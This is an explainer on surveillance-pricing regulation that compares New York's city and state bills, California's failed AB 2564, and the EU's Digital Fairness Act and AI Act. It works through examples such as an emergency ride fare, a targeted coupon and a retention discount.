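New York City's bill would let the city fine companies up to $1,000 per violation. It exempts "bona fide" discounts, such as loyalty programs and reductions for veterans and students. Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the council's vote, but the bill had not yet become law when Smalley reported on it the next day. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who campaigned for the bill, told Smalley that businesses might change their pricing nationwide if they had to change it for the city anyway.

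The council supported its case by citing a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company, who alleged that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Critics of personalized pricing have usually given this as a hypothetical example, and an allegation against an unnamed company is weak evidence that it has really happened.

### New York's One Fair Price Act

New York State's legislature passed the broadest of the state bills on June 4, 2026. The bill would replace the state's eleven-word notice with a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Clark (2026) reported in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that she was still undecided on November 19.

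The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. It exempts certain discounts from a reference price, which is a price that the seller has recently and openly offered to the public for a reasonable time. A seller can give these discounts on three main grounds:

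- The customer has joined a loyalty program with published terms. Members can get different discounts according to their past purchases.
- The customer says that he belongs to a broad group, such as veterans, teachers or older people. The seller can't infer this from other data.
- The customer has a certain history of purchases, returns or cancellations with that seller. The seller must disclose that it uses this history and can't combine it with other data, apart from membership of a loyalty program.

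The seller must give the discount to everyone who meets the disclosed criteria. The pharmacy with the $2 coupon could still aim it at occasional customers by offering it to anyone who hadn't bought anything for three months. But it couldn't use a secret score that predicted who would buy without a coupon. A regular customer could read the rule and decide whether to stay away for three months to get the coupon.

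This requirement would make such a coupon much less like Newcomb's problem. The customer would know how to qualify, so her choice would cause the discount instead of being evidence of the seller's prediction. The requirement would also make targeting less profitable, just as the shop in Acquisti and Varian's model earned less once customers expected a reward for refusing its first price.

The bill would replace the warning letter in New York's current law with five days' notice before the attorney general goes to court. A court could order the seller to compensate customers and fine it up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. If every display of a price counted as a violation, a seller could be fined nearly $200 million for 10,000 displays, up from $10 million under the current law. An earlier version also let consumers sue, but legislators removed that right during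 negotiations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The ban wouldn't apply to insurers or to prices based on creditworthiness. It also wouldn't protect business customers, such as the small firms that used ZipRecruiter. But it drops the current law's exemption for offering subscribers a price below the one in their contract.

Hochul could weaken the bill even if she signs it. Greenberg Traurig explains that New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the condition that the legislature am
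end it in the next session, which begins in January 2027. Advocates of the ban told Smalley they feared she would do this. Without changes, the ban would take effect 180 days after the bill became law, or on June 29, 2027 if she signed it on the last possible day.

### How California's bill died

California came close to passing its own restrictions in Assembly Bill 2564. According to the legislation-tracking website LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill by 42 votes to 21 on May 27, 2026. The Senate then amended it several times and passed it by 22 to 14 on August 31. The Assembly then had to approve the Senate's changes before the governor could consider the bill.

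August 31 was also the last day of the session. According to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*, the Assembly had until midnight to hold that vote and missed the deadline. The bill therefore died, although both houses had passed it. California requires a majority of all members, not just of those voting, and the bill had received only one vote more than it needed in each house.

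Supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next session, which begins on December 7. The California Retailers Association opposed AB 2564 as "overly broad" but says the legislature should stop companies from using personal information to charge people unfairly high prices, without restricting discounts. Maryland's law is close to this compromise, which would likewise let companies inflate list prices and then offer discounts based on personal data.

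### Harmful prices in the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's approach depends more on who the customer is. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member country. Despite its name, it covers both offline and online business.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the rule on personalized pricing in Article 13. A seller would break the rule by using a profile of the consumer to set a price in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm", if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A regulator would have to prove each element.

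The proposal also rewrites the EU's definition of vulnerability. The new definition covers disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recently bereaved person might qualify even if she is young and healthy.

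But people with sound judgment can still be easy to overcharge. The parent who needs a thermometer at two in the morning may know that $10 is more than the usual price but have nowhere else to buy one. A British insurance customer who renewed at a high price may just have been busy. If "impair" has its ordinary meaning, Article 13 might not protect either of them.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argues that vulnerability online depends on a person's situation. She says that financial pressure, exhaustion and loneliness, for example, can change how someone responds to a seller. BEUC, the main European consumer federation, had asked for a ban on any personalization that exploits vulnerabilities in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It also wanted to prevent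 most pricing based on tracking or profiling.

### What a seller knows with reasonable certainty

Industry groups worried that rules on vulnerability would force companies to learn more about their customers. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published before the proposal, warned of "real privacy costs". For example, a shop can't treat depressed customers differently unless it finds out who is depressed. The Commission answers that sellers don't have to process any extra personal data to work out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable.

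This protects privacy but leaves a large gap, because a seller can profit from a prediction that is far from certain. Suppose a ride-hailing app charges $20 for a trip and considers charging $30 to riders whose data suggest a medical emergency. All of these riders would pay $20. Those who really are in an emergency would also pay $30, but half of the others would refuse. If s is the share of them who are in an emergency, the average revenue from each at the higher fare is

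$30s + $15(1 − s) = $15 + $15s,

which is more than $20 when s is above one-third. (The threshold would be even lower if the calculation included the driver's pay, which the app saves when a rider refuses.) The app could therefore gain by raising the fare for a group in which most people aren't in an emergency. It could hardly be said to know "with reasonable certainty" that any particular rider was.

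The app's pricing program, if trained to maximize revenue, could learn that people who search for a hospital and then request a ride tend to accept higher fares, without predicting emergencies or classifying anyone as vulnerable. A rule about what a seller knows is hard to apply when nobody has formed a belief about the chooser, as in Lewis's computerized version of Newcomb's problem. Regulators could interpret the rule to cover facts that the seller's data made obvious, but stating this in the proposal would make it clearer.

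Under the proposal, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread violations across the EU. In cross-border cases, national authorities would be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

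### Manipulative design, AI agents and the AI Act

Article 10 of the proposal concerns how a seller presents an offer rather than the price. It prohibits any business from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. Domínguez de Olazábal says a blacklist of ten practices would include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

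Article 10 could therefore cover predictive selling that doesn't change prices. On the betting site in the FTC staff's example, one pop-up for a visitor who was about to leave might be legal, but a series of them that kept the visitor there probably wouldn't be. A shop that showed new parents expensive thermometers first would be a harder case, because it would be using a prediction to influence them, but they could still scroll down to the cheaper ones.

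The proposal also covers AI agents that act for consumers. Sibony and colleagues say further study is needed to determine whether it protects consumers well enough when they use agents or face personalized prices. Alavi and Nozari's experiment suggests that a ban on deception wouldn't be enough, because the buyer's agent revealed what kind of customer it represented even to a seller's agent instructed to be honest. To protect the buyer, a rule would have to limit how the seller uses this information, and Article 13 does so only for minors and vulnerable people.

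Since February 2025, another EU law, the AI Act of 2024, has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior (Article 5). It also bans systems that distort behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

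Financial harm can count as significant harm, and it can build up over time. A gambling company whose AI system found people in debt and pressed them to keep betting could plausibly break this rule. A ride-hailing app that charged a rider an extra $10 probably wouldn't, because the harm is small and she may have made an informed decision to pay. Under the AI Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

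### Three offers under each rule

Three examples show how these rules differ. In the first, the ride-hailing app infers from a rider's searches and destination that she has a medical emergency, and raises her fare from $20 to $30. In the second, an online shop predicts from a customer's browsing that he won't buy a coat, and sends him a coupon for 10% off. In the third, a company predicts from a subscriber's log-ins that he would cancel at $15 a month, and offers him the service for $10.

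| Rule | Higher fare in an emergency | Coupon for a likely non-buyer | Discount for a likely canceler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Not covered | Not covered; legal for groceries | Not covered; legal for groceries |
| Connecticut | Probably legal with a notice | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| New York State bill | Illegal | Illegal if based on browsing | Illegal if based on log-ins |
| Digital Fairness Act | Illegal if the app knows she is vulnerable and the fare is likely to cause harm | Usually legal | Usually legal, without repeated pressure |
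| AI Act | Probably legal | Usually legal | Usually legal |

Only New York's bill clearly prohibits the higher fare. It lets an app use a location the rider has knowingly shared to calculate the trip's length or assess local supply and demand, but not to infer from a hospital address that she will pay more. In Connecticut, a notice that her data had increased the price would do little for a rider who needed to leave at once.

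Even New York's bill might not protect airline passengers, because the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 prevents states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices. The traveler flying to a funeral, one of advocates' most common examples, may therefore need a federal law to protect her. The Digital Fairness Act would not face this obstacle in Europe, but the traveler would still have to show that the airline knew she was vulnerable.

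New York's bill would prohibit the coupon because looking at a coat isn't part of a customer's purchase history. The shop could instead tell him about a sale open to everyone. The bill allows sellers to advertise such sales to people they want to attract or win back, unless those people have opted out.

The subscriber's case is harder to judge because a ban could raise or lower the price for people like him. Suppose a service costs nothing to supply and has 100 subscribers, 80 of whom would pay $15 and 20 of whom would pay only $10. If a ban keeps the company from telling them apart, it earns most by charging everyone $15, and 20 people cancel. But if only 60 would pay $15, it earns more by charging everyone $10. The ban then saves those 60 people $5 each, and the other 40 still pay $10.

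The company could also replace its prediction with a published rule. New York's bill counts cancellations as part of a customer's purchase history, so the company could offer $10 to anyone who had canceled. A subscriber who wanted the lower price would no longer have to seem like someone who would refuse $15. He could cancel and come back when the offer arrived, though he would lose the service in the meantime. The company would then give discounts to some people who would have paid $15, so it might decide to offer no discounts.

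### Whether bans would end discounts

The main objection to the American bans is that consumers would lose discounts. The Business Council's *S.8623 May / A.9349 Torres*, a memo from New York State's largest business lobby, says the state bill would inadvertently prohibit personalized coupons and loyalty rewards. In November the group began a six-figure campaign against the state bill and a similar New York City bill. In response to the objection, a sponsors' document from the New York State Senate (2026) says the state bill preserves loyalty and promotional programs if sellers offer them fairly and disclose the criteria.

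The final text supports the sponsors' position on ordinary loyalty programs and the Business Council's position on some targeted coupons. The Business Council (2026) gives the example of a shopper who leaves an item in an online cart and receives an extra 10% off. The council was objecting to an earlier version, but the final version also rules out personal discounts based on any data it doesn't specifically permit, and an abandoned cart isn't a purchase. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes the Business Council's interpretation, according to Clark. Her office would enforce the law and could issue regulations, so it could settle some doubtful cases.

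Losing these coupons wouldn't necessarily make shoppers worse off as a group. Personalization at the home decor retailer shifted discounts to people who needed persuading, so a ban could shift some discounts back. This would help loyal customers but hurt those who could afford the goods only with a large coupon. The ZipRecruiter study also suggests that limiting a seller's data can hurt buyers as well as help them.

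A law that permits discounts also has to deal with list prices that few people pay. California State Senator Catherine Blakespear told her colleagues that companies had offered sales and coupons for most of modern history without surveillance pricing. She said AB 2564 would stop customized prices that companies could inflate and "then artificially discount". New York's definition of a reference price is a better safeguard than Maryland's undefined "higher price", because it would prevent a grocer from inventing a $9 price for cereal on the day it sent out the discounts.

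The grocer could still charge $9 openly for a few months, then give most customers money off under published criteria. The higher price would be genuine, even if hardly anyone paid it. The grocer could also get around the bill by holding a sale that was open to everyone but advertising it only to customers who seemed unlikely to buy. Regular customers would pay full price unless they came across the sale. Whether such a sale was "generally available", as the bill requires, might depend on how easily they could find it.

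### Whether anyone could enforce them

Activists complained that Maryland's law was basically toothless, according to Gizmodo, and its enforcement provisions support that complaint. The state must give a store 45 days to correct a violation and can't take it to court if it does. Customers can't sue under the act either. A store could therefore charge a forbidden price until it received a notice, then stop and keep the money.

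New York's bill provides for larger fines and compensation, but a regulator would still have to detect violations, which is hard to do by comparing prices. The bill partly addresses this by also forbidding sellers to collect, use or share personal data for surveillance pricing. An investigator with access to a company's records could look for browsing histories in its pricing program, without having to find two customers who paid different prices. A supplier of pricing software would generally be liable only if it recklessly disregarded its client's violation.

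Under Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act, the same records might not be enough to prove a violation. The records could show that an app charged riders more after they had searched for a hospital, but the regulator would also have to prove that the company knew with reasonable certainty that a rider was vulnerable, and that the fare was likely to harm her. A company could make its knowledge harder to prove by never investigating why those riders were willing to pay more.
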